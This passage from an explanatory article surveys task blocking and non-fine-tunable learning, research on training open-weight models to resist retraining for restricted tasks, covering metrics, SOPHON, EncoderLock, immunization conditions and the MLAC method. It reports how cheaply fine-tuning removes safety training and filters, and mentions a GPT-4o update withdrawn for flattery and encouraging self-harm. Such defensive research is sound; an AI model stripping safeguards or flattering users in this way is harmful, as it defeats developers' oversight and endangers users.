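# Non-fine-tunable learning and task blocking: training models that resist adaptation to restricted tasks

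## Why released models can be retrained, and the idea of blocking a task

Task blocking means training an AI model so that other people find it hard to retrain for a particular use. Many developers now publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and retrain, and after release they have no say in what the models are retrained for. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers make resistance to retraining one of their training goals before release, and named this idea task blocking. The term non-fine-tunable learning, which dates from 2024, describes much the same aim. The use that the developer wants to obstruct is called the restricted task. The developer is called the defender, and a person who retrains the released model for that task is called the attacker.

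### How training works, and why a second round is cheap

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, its weights or parameters, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The leading language models have upwards of a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. Training from scratch starts with random values. The trainer feeds in an example, say a passage of text with the next word hidden, and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the output is far from the right answer and small when it is close. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Moving every weight a little way against its gradient therefore lowers the loss. In its simplest form, one training step is:

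new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the move. Training is slow if the rate is too small, but if it is too large, the weights overshoot and the loss can go up. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into moves. Plain gradient descent uses the formula above unchanged. Adam, a common choice, also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale the move. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and a run can take from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands of steps.

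Gradient descent does not depend on where the starting weights came from, so anyone with a model's weights and some data can compute a gradient and update the weights.

Pre-training is the long first run, over broad data, and fine-tuning is further training of the resulting model on data for a particular task. Pre-training uses far more data. SmolLM3, a small open language model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of broad text and then 37.5 billion for post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. For Olmo 7B the figures are about 6.1 trillion and 45 billion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects these numbers, which give ratios of roughly 300 to one and 135 to one. The difference in time is smaller but still large. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report puts the development of a 32-billion-parameter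 model at about 56 days on 1,024 high-end graphics processors, of which post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. An attacker who starts from the released file does not have to repeat the other 47 days of work.

Fine-tuning needs little data and compute because pre-training has already done most of the learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this head start in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* by fine-tuning pre-trained language models on datasets of fixed size and calculating how much data a network of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch. When fine-tuning data was scarce, the amount of data that pre-training in effect supplied followed a power law in the number of weights and the size of the fine-tuning dataset. Pre-training thus acted as a multiplier on the fine-tuning data. Making networks larger eventually stopped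 helping when they were trained from scratch on a small dataset, but kept helping, at a slower rate, when they were pre-trained. Image models show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pre-training data mattered most for performance on later tasks, while the amount of fine-tuning data had a comparatively modest effect. Task blocking can be thought of as an attempt to reduce the multiplier from pre-training to one for the restricted task without changing it for other tasks.

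### Three ways to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. It is flexible but needs a lot of memory, because the machine has to store a gradient and the optimizer's running averages for each weight, often at higher numerical precision than the weights themselves. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

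Training only a new final layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. In many networks, this small layer, called the head, converts the features computed by the rest of the network, the body, into an answer. Several heads can share one body. Henderson and colleagues used a single network with one head to identify the profession of a person in a biography, which they treated as the permitted task, and another to identify the person's gender, which they treated as the harmful one. A new head can only recombine features that the body already computes, so this method works well only when those features suit the new task.

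Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies in between. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model runs with W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant and training changes only A and B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, they have about 131,000 entries together, 128 times fewer. The smaller dimension, here 16, is called the rank. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes LoRA as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models.

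An attacker gives up little by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with ranks from 1 to 512 and a separate search for the best learning rate in each condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning (training on a reward for good answers) it did so even at rank 1. It fell behind once the dataset outgrew the capacity of the added matrices. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing that work, LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning. Other comparisons found that LoRA performed slightly worse, though hardly by enough to deter an attacker. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an average shortfall of 1.96 points over more than 100 tasks on an older, smaller model, and one of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage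 points when both methods are tuned the same way.

The choice of fine-tuning method and learning rate matters when testing a blocked model. In the Thinking Machines experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a defender who tests only one method at one learning rate learns little about whether the block holds under other methods and rates.

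### Why ordinary safeguards do not bind whoever holds the weights

A model has open weights when its parameters are publicly available for download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

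The best open models are also only months behind closed ones in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

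Companies that keep their weights private rely heavily on filters, separate programs that inspect a request or an output and block it if it looks harmful. Filters work when the company runs the model, but a user who runs it themselves can remove the filter by deleting a few lines of code. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank image, and Henderson and colleagues cite a Reddit tutorial on removing it "in 5 seconds".

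Developers also fine-tune models to decline harmful requests, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. This refusal training changes the weights, so it can't be removed by deleting a file, but more training can reverse it. Among the cases that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with LoRA for under 200 dollars of computing, Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker can prompt the safety-trained model itself to generate the harmful training examples. Closed models are vulnerable too. Zhan and colleagues removed such protections from one through its developer's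 paid fine-tuning service, though a company that runs such a service can at least watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to Tse and colleagues, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for everyone else.

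### The case for making the weights themselves resistant

Henderson and colleagues argued for task blocking largely because they found that each existing way of preventing misuse leaves a gap once the weights are in circulation.

Export controls are the clearest case. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips. This hampers pre-training, which needs many of these chips, but fine-tuning needs fewer. With LoRA-like adapters and quantization, which stores each weight in eight or even four bits, people could already adapt large models on ordinary hardware, and one open-source project ran multi-billion-parameter Llama models on a MacBook Pro. Controls on software, by contrast, are too narrow. A 2020 American rule on the automated analysis of satellite imagery covers only programs that meet four detailed criteria, including having a graphical interface, so it does not cover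 a general-purpose image model that someone adapts to the same job.

Gated access means vetting users, or making them agree to terms, before they can download a model. Meta released the first Llama this way, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent. Developers still use gates. The download page for the Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) records users' agreement to an acceptable-use policy, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. A gate can delay release and give defenders time to prepare, but it can't stop people who have downloaded the weights from sharing them. Offering the model only through a company's own servers avoids such leaks, but Henderson and colleagues argued that every developer able to build a comparable model would have to do the same.

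Licences can forbid listed uses, but enforcing them requires somebody to find the offender and a court with jurisdiction. Later evidence suggests that the terms often get lost well before enforcement. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited 2.14 million repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They traced chains of fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants of models with use restrictions, and found that public evidence of the restrictions halved with every 1.31 steps. The audit measured disclosure, and a descendant whose page omits the terms may still be legally bound by them. Many models have no such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds permissive licences on 61.4% of the top 500 models and argues that the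 most common of these, Apache 2.0, does not legally allow limits on use.

Because safety tuning can also be reversed, Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should optimize the parameters themselves for safety "as a last line of defense". They were also concerned that regulators might restrict access to open models if people regularly adapted them for harm, which would limit outside audits and safety research that closed models do not allow. Governments have not settled whether to restrict open weights. A US agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify doing so, and the voluntary American safety review of 2026 apparently leaves open models out, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. China is moving toward restrictions. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*,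 describe an emerging scheme that allows free release of basic capabilities, requires security review for frontier ones and limits the most sensitive to domestic use.

Under the 2023 proposal, an attacker should need so much more data, computing power or skill that starting from the released model looks no better than starting from scratch, while the model stays useful for everything else. Henderson and colleagues expected attackers to learn to overcome some techniques, and they noted that one could always reset parts of a blocked network, or in the extreme most of it, and retrain them. But doing so throws away much of the expensive pre-training, which is the outcome the defender wants. Three years later, Casper and colleagues, Henderson among them, wrote that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that the practical hope is to make the job onerous. They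 are unsure whether even that is achievable, since withstanding thousands of training steps may add only minutes and tens of dollars to an attack.

The defender must decide in advance which tasks count as harmful, which is a value judgement, and must gather data on them, which can itself be hazardous. Blocking also seems open to an objection that Henderson and colleagues raised against gated access, that an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without the protection. Every unblocked model already released stays available for good. Blocking would therefore be most useful for a model that is clearly ahead of its open rivals, and only for as long as it stays ahead. Raschka puts the leading Chinese and American open-weight models about three months apart.

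Researchers have tried several ways to block a task. The original method trains against a simulated attacker. Inside the training loop, the defender briefly fine-tunes the model on the restricted task, measures what an attacker would gain, and adjusts the starting weights to shrink that gain. Other methods reshape the loss around the released weights so that gradient descent on harmful data makes slow progress. Some tie the restricted task to the model's general ability, so that training the model on the task damages that ability. Others remove the knowledge or internal features that give a pre-trained model its head start in fine-tuning. Some researchers try to impede all fine-tuning, which means the defender doesn't have to specify the harm in advance but also puts legitimate adaptation at risk.

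## What it means for a model to resist fine-tuning

Before testing a block, a defender has to define success. The earliest work on confining a model to certain uses evaluated the model only as its owner released it. Later definitions cover what happens after an attacker trains the model further, but they differ on how to score the attack and on what legitimate users must still be able to do.

### Failing on a domain at release

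Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to protect trained models as commercial property. Earlier protections controlled who could use a model, but an authorized user could still run it on any data. Wang and colleagues worked with image classifiers and two domains, a domain being a body of inputs of one kind, such as photographs of house numbers or scans of handwritten envelopes. The model should do well on the permitted domain and badly on the restricted one. They started from this loss:

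L = L_permitted − min(β, α × L_restricted)

Both error terms are KL divergences, which grow as the model's predicted probabilities move away from the correct labels. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the error on the permitted domain and raises it on the restricted one. The constant α (0.1 in the experiments) scales the second term. The cap β (1.0) keeps the restricted error, which has no upper limit, from dominating the loss.

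A network can satisfy this loss by changing little more than its final classifier. The features underneath would then stay useful, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could repair the classifier with a few labelled examples. So they also rewarded the network for separating the two domains' features:

L = L_permitted − min(β, α × L_restricted × D)

D is a scaled and capped version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points. The similarity of two feature vectors is e raised to the negative of their squared distance. The discrepancy is the average similarity within the permitted domain, plus the average within the restricted domain, minus twice the average between the two domains. It is zero when both domains have the same distribution of features and grows as the distributions move apart.

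On five datasets of digits, accuracy on the restricted domain fell by roughly 80% in relative terms, to near the 10% that guessing would give. In the most extreme case, it fell from 97.0% to 11.7%. Accuracy on the permitted domain fell by 1 to 2%. A variant that used no restricted data, only synthetic images generated around the permitted domain, did nearly as well on most datasets.

Both error terms and D depend only on the released weights, so the loss would be the same whether an attacker needed ten training steps or ten million to recover the restricted task. High error can also hide good features. For example, a classifier that always answers one digit too high has zero accuracy, but an attacker only has to relabel its outputs. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) reports that one later method trains this sort of mistake into the model. Of the eleven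 works the paper surveys, only three tested fine-tuning on restricted data, and none of the five methods it benchmarks fully resisted such fine-tuning.

### Retraining the classifier, then the whole network

*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces EncoderLock, a defence against probing, in which an attacker trains only a new classifier head on the frozen body of a network, called the encoder. The attacker sees the features but not the encoder's weights, has perhaps a tenth of the restricted dataset, and can choose any classifier, optimizer and learning rate.

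The defender works in rounds. First, it compares each weight's gradient on the restricted domain with its gradient on the permitted one and selects the weights with the highest ratios, which matter for the restricted task but little for the permitted one. It then changes only those weights, to lower the loss

L_permitted + log(1 + α × L_permitted / L_restricted)

Finally, it trains a new classifier from random weights on the altered encoder, as an attacker would. If the classifier still does well on the restricted domain, another round follows, until the classifier's accuracy falls below a target or the defender has changed as many weights as allowed. In effect, the encoder minimizes the loss, while the attacker's classifier maximizes it by getting better at the restricted task.

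On the digit datasets, new classifiers trained on a locked encoder were on average 64 to 86% less accurate on restricted domains, in relative terms, than classifiers trained on the original. Accuracy on permitted domains fell by at most 3.5%, and locking changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average. In a more realistic test, the restricted task was classifying types of military vehicle. Probing the original encoder gave 60.55% accuracy. After locking, this fell to 11.48% when the defender had labelled examples, 18.34% when it had only unlabelled ones, and 23.69% when it had no examples and used synthetic images generated from text descriptions. Locking was harder when the permitted and restricted domains were similar. An encoder trained on handwritten digits still supported 32% accuracy on a set of 47 handwritten characters, well above the 2% expected from guessing.

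Ding and colleagues also explain why non-transferable learning fails against probing. They plotted the features of a model trained that way and found that the restricted domain's features had moved away from the permitted domain's. But images of the same digit still clustered together, so a new classifier could easily tell the digits apart.

An attacker who has the weights has no reason to leave the encoder frozen. *Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows the attacker to fine-tune the whole network. Its defence prunes the network by setting weights to zero, up to 99% of them by default. While pruning, it raises the error on the restricted domain and pulls the average features of the restricted classes together relative to the spread within each class, so that the classes become harder to separate.

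They also changed how to score the result. Accuracy after fine-tuning on one fixed amount of data can mislead, because a pre-trained model helps most when data is scarce. They fine-tuned the protected model on datasets of increasing size, plotted its accuracy against the logarithm of the sample size, and did the same for a network trained from scratch on the same data. The area between the two curves is the SLC-AUC (sample-wise learning curve, area under the curve). It is positive if pre-training still helps the attacker and negative if starting from random weights works better.

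The pruned models averaged −0.54. In the published comparison on one architecture, across 20 pairs of digit datasets, their scores ranged from −1.56 to 0.51 and averaged about −0.40, whereas models trained by the method of Wang and colleagues scored between 0.16 and 1.64. Four of the 20 pairs still had positive scores after pruning. The two highest scores, both about 0.5, came from pairing house-number photographs with synthetic colour digits, which look similar, in each direction. Each attack ran for only 30 passes through the data, so the scores do not rule out that a longer attack would succeed.

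### Data costs and compute costs

Henderson and colleagues had already proposed two measures, because an attacker may be short of data or computing power. Both measures are relative to a randomly initialized network.

The first is the gain in performance from starting with the released model when the attacker has n examples:

E_data(n) = max M(f(θ, D_n)) − max M(f(θ_random, D_n))

Here θ is the released weights, θ_random is a set of random weights, D_n is a dataset of n examples, and M is a performance score such as accuracy. Each maximum is taken over F, the set of training procedures f available to the attacker, so each starting point is scored with the best procedure the attacker can find. Averaging over several values of n gives the overall data measure. A blocked model should score zero or less. The SLC-AUC is similar, but it compares two curves produced by a fixed training recipe instead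 of searching for the best one.

With plentiful data even a random network may learn the task well, and the benefit of pre-training is then mostly speed. The second measure fixes a level of performance p and counts what the attacker saves in reaching it:

E_compute(p) = C(F, θ_random, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C is the work needed to run procedures from F until one produces a model with performance p. It can be measured in training steps, arithmetic operations, hours or the number of settings tried. Again, the defender wants the saving to be zero or less on the restricted task but to remain for desired tasks. Henderson and colleagues measured only how much data adaptation required in their experiments.

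The two can differ, as in this invented example. The restricted task has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. An attacker searches for good settings and gets the following results.

| Starting weights | Accuracy, 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | Steps to 85% with 10,000 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 52% | 58% | 70% | 88% | 8,000 |
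| Pre-trained | 75% | 85% | 91% | 94% | 400 |
| Blocked | 50% | 55% | 69% | 92% | 2,000 |

The ordinary pre-trained model beats the random one by 23, 27, 21 and 6 percentage points, an average of 19.25. For the blocked model, the differences are −2, −3, −1 and +4, an average of −0.5, so the block succeeds by the averaged data measure. The SLC-AUC is consistent with this result, falling from about 0.63 to −0.03 when calculated on a base-10 logarithmic axis with accuracy written as a fraction. But the average obscures an important exception, since an attacker with 10,000 examples still gains four points from the blocked model.

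The block fails when measured by how much compute the model saves the attacker. The pre-trained model saves 7,600 steps and the blocked model still saves 6,000, so blocking removed only about a fifth of the saving, even though it made the attack five times as long.

Recent work on language models tends to count training effort, though often against a different baseline. *DETER* (2026) counts the fine-tuning tokens a protected model needs to match the loss of an ordinarily pre-trained model on medical text. It divides this by the number needed by a model whose pre-training data was filtered to exclude the restricted domain. The filtered model has still learned ordinary English and should need much less training than a random network, so a ratio of one can leave the attacker far better off than starting from scratch. This is a lower bar than Henderson and colleagues set, but a sensible one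 for models that few attackers could afford to train themselves. In one of its tests, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) counts the optimizer steps each model needs to reach 90% accuracy at the fastest of three learning rates for that model.

### Turning the goal into an optimization problem

The measures above score a finished model. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which named non-fine-tunable learning, states the goal as a problem for the defender to solve during training. The model should keep its performance on the original domain (intactness), do badly on the restricted domain when released (non-transferability), and still do badly there after fine-tuning (non-fine-tunability). The paper's inequality for non-fine-tunability has the same expression on both sides. The right-hand side should presumably refer to the fine-tuned original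 model.

Let f₀ be the original model, f_θ the protected one, and φ a fine-tuning procedure drawn from a collection Φ. E stands for an average, over examples and, where φ appears, over procedures too. The problem is then:

minimize −E[L_restricted(φ(f_θ))]

subject to E[max(0, L_permitted(f_θ) − L_permitted(f₀))] < λ

The first line maximizes the loss on the restricted task after fine-tuning. The second keeps the damage to the permitted task within a tolerance λ. The max ensures that only examples on which the protected model does worse than the original contribute to this damage, so improvements on some examples cannot offset losses on others. If φ leaves the model unchanged, the first line reduces to the objective of non-transferable learning.

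Constrained problems of this kind are hard to solve, so Deng and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty:

minimize −E[L_restricted(φ(f_θ))] + μ × E[L_permitted(f_θ)]

The weight μ sets how much permitted performance counts relative to resistance. This version is easier to train, but it no longer sets a fixed limit on how much permitted performance can drop. A big enough gain in resistance can now outweigh a loss on the permitted task, so the defender has to check after training that the model still performs well on that task. The first term is still hard to compute because φ is itself a long training run with no formula for its result, so the defender can only approximate it.

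Neither version includes the random network. Deng and colleagues use it later to judge attacks. They call an attack partially successful if fine-tuning the protected model beats training from scratch but falls short of fine-tuning the original. In the invented example, the attack meets this criterion at 10,000 examples, where the blocked model reaches 92%, compared with 88% for training from scratch and 94% for fine-tuning the original.

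The two formulations also treat the choice of procedure differently. Henderson and colleagues take the maximum over F, whereas the SOPHON objective averages over Φ. Suppose a block holds at nine of ten learning rates and fails at the other. The average still looks good, but an attacker who tries all ten will get through. The maximum is therefore the right quantity for evaluating a block against someone deliberately looking for a weakness.

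### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) studies language models and assumes that the attacker has enough harmful data but cannot afford to train such a model from scratch. A comparison with random weights has little point under that assumption, so the paper sets a ceiling on harmfulness, measured by something like a toxicity classifier, and proposes four conditions.

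The first is resistance. A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness stays below the ceiling however long the attacker fine-tunes it, and weak resistance if crossing the ceiling takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. The recommended ceiling is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A model that is only less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack would not count as defended, though this may be a useful first target for research.

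In the invented example, suppose the model becomes harmful at 85% accuracy on the restricted task and the attacker can fine-tune for 1,000 steps. The ordinary pre-trained model reaches 85% after 400 steps, so it fails the test for weak resistance. The blocked model needs 2,000 steps, so it passes, even though that is only a quarter of the steps needed to train a model from scratch. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget and the baseline.

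The second condition, stability, means that the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks and is no easier to trick into harmful answers through prompts alone. The third, generalization, means that the defence holds when the attacker's examples differ from the defender's. In the easier version, both sets come from the same domain, such as separate samples of toxic text. In the harder version, the domains differ. For example, a defence trained on toxic text has to withstand an attacker who fine-tunes on answers to harmful questions. The easier version is close to a minimum requirement, since a defender will rarely have the attacker's dataset.

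The fourth condition, trainability, means that users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks, reaching about the same performance as the original would in nearly the same number of steps. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing this on tasks the model initially does badly, so that there is room for improvement. It treats the condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune at all is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. But it warns that without trainability, people with harmless aims would want to undo the defence.

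### Whether harmless fine-tuning must still work

The definitions differ most in what a blocked model must still be able to do. Henderson and colleagues wanted it to support either good predictions or good fine-tuning on desired tasks. Their experiments focused on predictions, and they left preserving fine-tuning in general to later work. SOPHON constrains the loss of f_θ on its original task before anyone fine-tunes it, so a model that performs that task perfectly but can learn nothing else would satisfy the constraint. EncoderLock lets users apply the encoder to domains that are neither permitted nor restricted, but doesn't guarantee the results. In its experiments, blocking military vehicles harmed classifiers for weapons more than classifiers for ordinary vehicles.

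*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) aims to make fine-tuning ineffective on any task for everyone except authorized users. The developer keeps a secret about how it trained the model, and this secret lets authorized users fine-tune it. The method deliberately denies the general public the trainability that the immunization conditions require.

The sensible position depends on why the developer is releasing the weights. If people only need to run the model, it may be enough for its existing abilities to stay intact. But many people download open weights to adapt them, and for such a release it seems odd to treat trainability as optional, since the developer could get much the same protection by keeping the weights private.

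### What the attacker may try, and why

Each of these definitions depends on the set of procedures the attacker is allowed to use. For EncoderLock, the set contains every way of training a classifier on frozen features, while for Non-Transferable Pruning it includes updates to all the weights. Henderson and colleagues let the set, F, cover simple fine-tuning, a search over its settings and, in principle, more advanced methods. The size of F roughly represents the attacker's resources. In their tests, the attacker could make 50 fine-tuning runs, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers. The defender trains against a smaller set that approximates F, so it never trains against every procedure the attacker could use.

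An attacker can always discard the released weights and train from random ones. If F includes this option, the best result from the blocked model can't be worse than the best result from scratch, apart from the resources spent trying both. The data measure then can't fall much below zero. A strongly negative SLC-AUC means that fine-tuning the released weights is worse than training from scratch, but it gives no more protection than a score of zero against someone willing to start over. Similarly, strong resistance can hold only against attackers who keep the released weights or lack the resources to replace them.

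A fair test should also include attackers who know how the defence works. If a defence relies on attackers using ordinary gradient descent, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests attacking it with Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. The paper's framework covers supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples with target answers, but not attacks that use reinforcement learning.

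How large the set of fine-tuning procedures should be depends on whom the defender is worried about. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a safety regime from a security regime. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and the developer wants to prevent accidental misuse, such as a user removing a model's refusals while training it for something else, or a model learning unsafe behaviour because the training reward happens to favour it. Standard procedures with common settings are a reasonable test, and an average over them may be informative. In the security regime, a motivated attacker with some level of skill and money looks for whatever works. The defender has to consider the best procedure that attacker could carry out, including ones that nobody has published yet.

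Rosati and colleagues conclude that defences that slow training can be useful in the safety regime but offer little against well-resourced attackers. They argue that a large training bill may deter people with few resources, but not a state that wants to develop weapons. They acknowledge as a limitation that their own method slows training on all data, harmful or not. This is a particular problem in the safety regime, where the people at risk of an accident are mostly fine-tuning the model for legitimate reasons.

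## Meta-learned adversarial censoring: training against a simulated attacker

Henderson and colleagues proposed both the goal of task blocking and a method for it, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). The defender repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the restricted task, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt will do worse. MLAC combines two older techniques. Meta-learning optimizes a model's weights for how they respond to further training. Adversarial censoring removes information from a network's features by training the network against a classifier trained to detect that information.

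### Choosing weights by how well they train

Ordinary training lowers the loss of the current weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked instead for weights that would have a low loss after a few more training steps on a new task. They wanted models that could learn from a handful of examples. Their algorithm, MAML, starts from weights θ and takes a trial step on one task:

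θ′ = θ − α × ∇L(θ)

Here ∇ stands for the gradient and α is a learning rate. The algorithm then measures the loss of θ′ on fresh examples of the same task and moves the starting weights to lower it:

new θ = θ − β × ∇_θ L(θ′)

The subscript means the gradient is taken with respect to the starting weights, and β is a second learning rate. The trial run, which may have several steps, is the inner loop. The algorithm discards the weights it produces, and only the second update, the outer loop, changes the model. Over many tasks, θ settles at values from which a little training greatly improves performance on a task.

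In one experiment, each task was to fit a sine wave with its own height and phase. After meta-training, a small network could fit a new wave from five points. It also kept improving over further steps, although the outer loop had optimized only for performance after the first step.

Blocking keeps the inner loop and reverses the sign of the outer one:

new θ = θ + β × ∇_θ L_restricted(θ′)

The defender now looks for a starting point from which training on the restricted task achieves little. With MAML, the benefit unsurprisingly lasts beyond the simulated steps, because a user who keeps fine-tuning the model moves the loss in the direction its designer wanted. But an attacker who keeps fine-tuning a blocked model works against the defender at every step, and the outer update does not account for steps after the simulation ends.

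### Why gradients through a training run are expensive

The outer update needs to know how a small change in θ would alter the loss at the end of the inner loop. By the chain rule, the answer for one inner step is

∇_θ L(θ′) = (I − αH) × ∇L(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Each further inner step adds another factor of this kind. Software can multiply by H without writing the matrix out, but this takes an extra pass through the network for every step, and the computer has to keep the whole inner path in memory.

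In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) point out a further problem: the final weights depend less and less on the starting weights as the inner loop gets longer. For example, in a model with a single weight w and loss ½hw², each gradient step multiplies w by 1 − αh. If αh is 0.1, a small change in the starting weight shrinks to 18.5% of its size after 16 steps and to about 0.1% after 64, so a long simulation gives almost no information about which way to move the starting weight. They got around both problems by penalizing the inner loop for moving far from θ, which lets them calculate the gradient from the end point alone. That penalty suits a user who wants to avoid overfitting to a few examples, but an attacker has no reason to stay close to the released weights.

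A cruder remedy is to leave out the extra factors. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) describes this first-order approximation. The outer loop treats the inner updates as constants, so it computes the ordinary gradient at the adapted weights and applies it to the starting weights. In the one-weight example, this replaces the factor of 0.185 with 1, which changes only the length of the step. In a real network, the missing factors differ across directions, so the approximate gradient may also point the wrong way.

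Dropping the second derivatives hardly changed MAML's accuracy. When Finn and colleagues tested both versions on classifying images into five new categories, the exact version reached 48.70% with one example per category and the approximate version reached 48.07%. With five examples per category, the figures were 63.11% and 63.15%. The approximation also made the network's computations about 33% faster. Nichol and colleagues worked out that, when the steps are few and small, the approximation keeps the part of the gradient that lowers the average loss, but only half of the part that makes a step on one batch of data help with the next.

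Blocking needs to hold over much longer runs. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that tries to keep the loss on safe answers low after an attack, and bounds the relative error of the first-order gradient by

η × (M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train))

plus terms that vanish faster as the learning rate η shrinks. T_train is the number of simulated steps and T_test the number the attacker will take. M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first stays even when the two lengths match, because it comes from the omitted second derivatives. This is only an upper bound, and it assumes that the attacker uses the defender's data and learning rate, but it gives a reason to simulate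 long attacks. The difficulty is the price, since the usual method runs a fresh inner loop for every outer step.

### Training against a classifier that looks for the restricted information

The other half of MLAC comes from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015), which aimed to learn features that can predict, say, someone's income without revealing their gender. An encoder network turns the input into features, and an adversary network is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from those features. The two take turns updating their weights. The adversary updates its weights to predict better, and the encoder updates its own to make the adversary fail while keeping the features useful for the permitted prediction. Without that last requirement, the encoder could make the adversary fail by producing the same features for every input.

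Edwards and Storkey noted that the encoder and adversary have to be well matched. An adversary that is too good gives the encoder only a weak gradient, and one that is too poor gives it a gradient with no useful information.

An encoder that defeats the adversary it was trained against may still contain the information it was meant to hide. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, as inferred from location and wording. By the end of training, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, which reached 56.0%. When the hidden attribute was gender, the new classifier reached 58.5%, only slightly below the 60.1% it reached on an encoder trained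 without censoring. An attacker who can also retrain the encoder is in an even better position.

### One round of MLAC

MLAC replaces the adversary that reads fixed features with one that fine-tunes the network. The model has a body with weights θ, a head for the desired task and a head for the restricted task. The restricted head and the inner learning rate belong to the simulated attacker, and both improve during training. Each round has five steps.

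1. Sample a fine-tuning procedure from a stand-in for the real attacker's options. Henderson and colleagues restricted the stand-in to ordinary fine-tuning near its best settings, for example K steps of Adam.
2. Attach the attacker's head to a copy of the body and train both on the restricted task for K steps, using the attacker's current learning rate.
3. Measure the restricted loss on a separate batch after every one of the K steps, and take the average.
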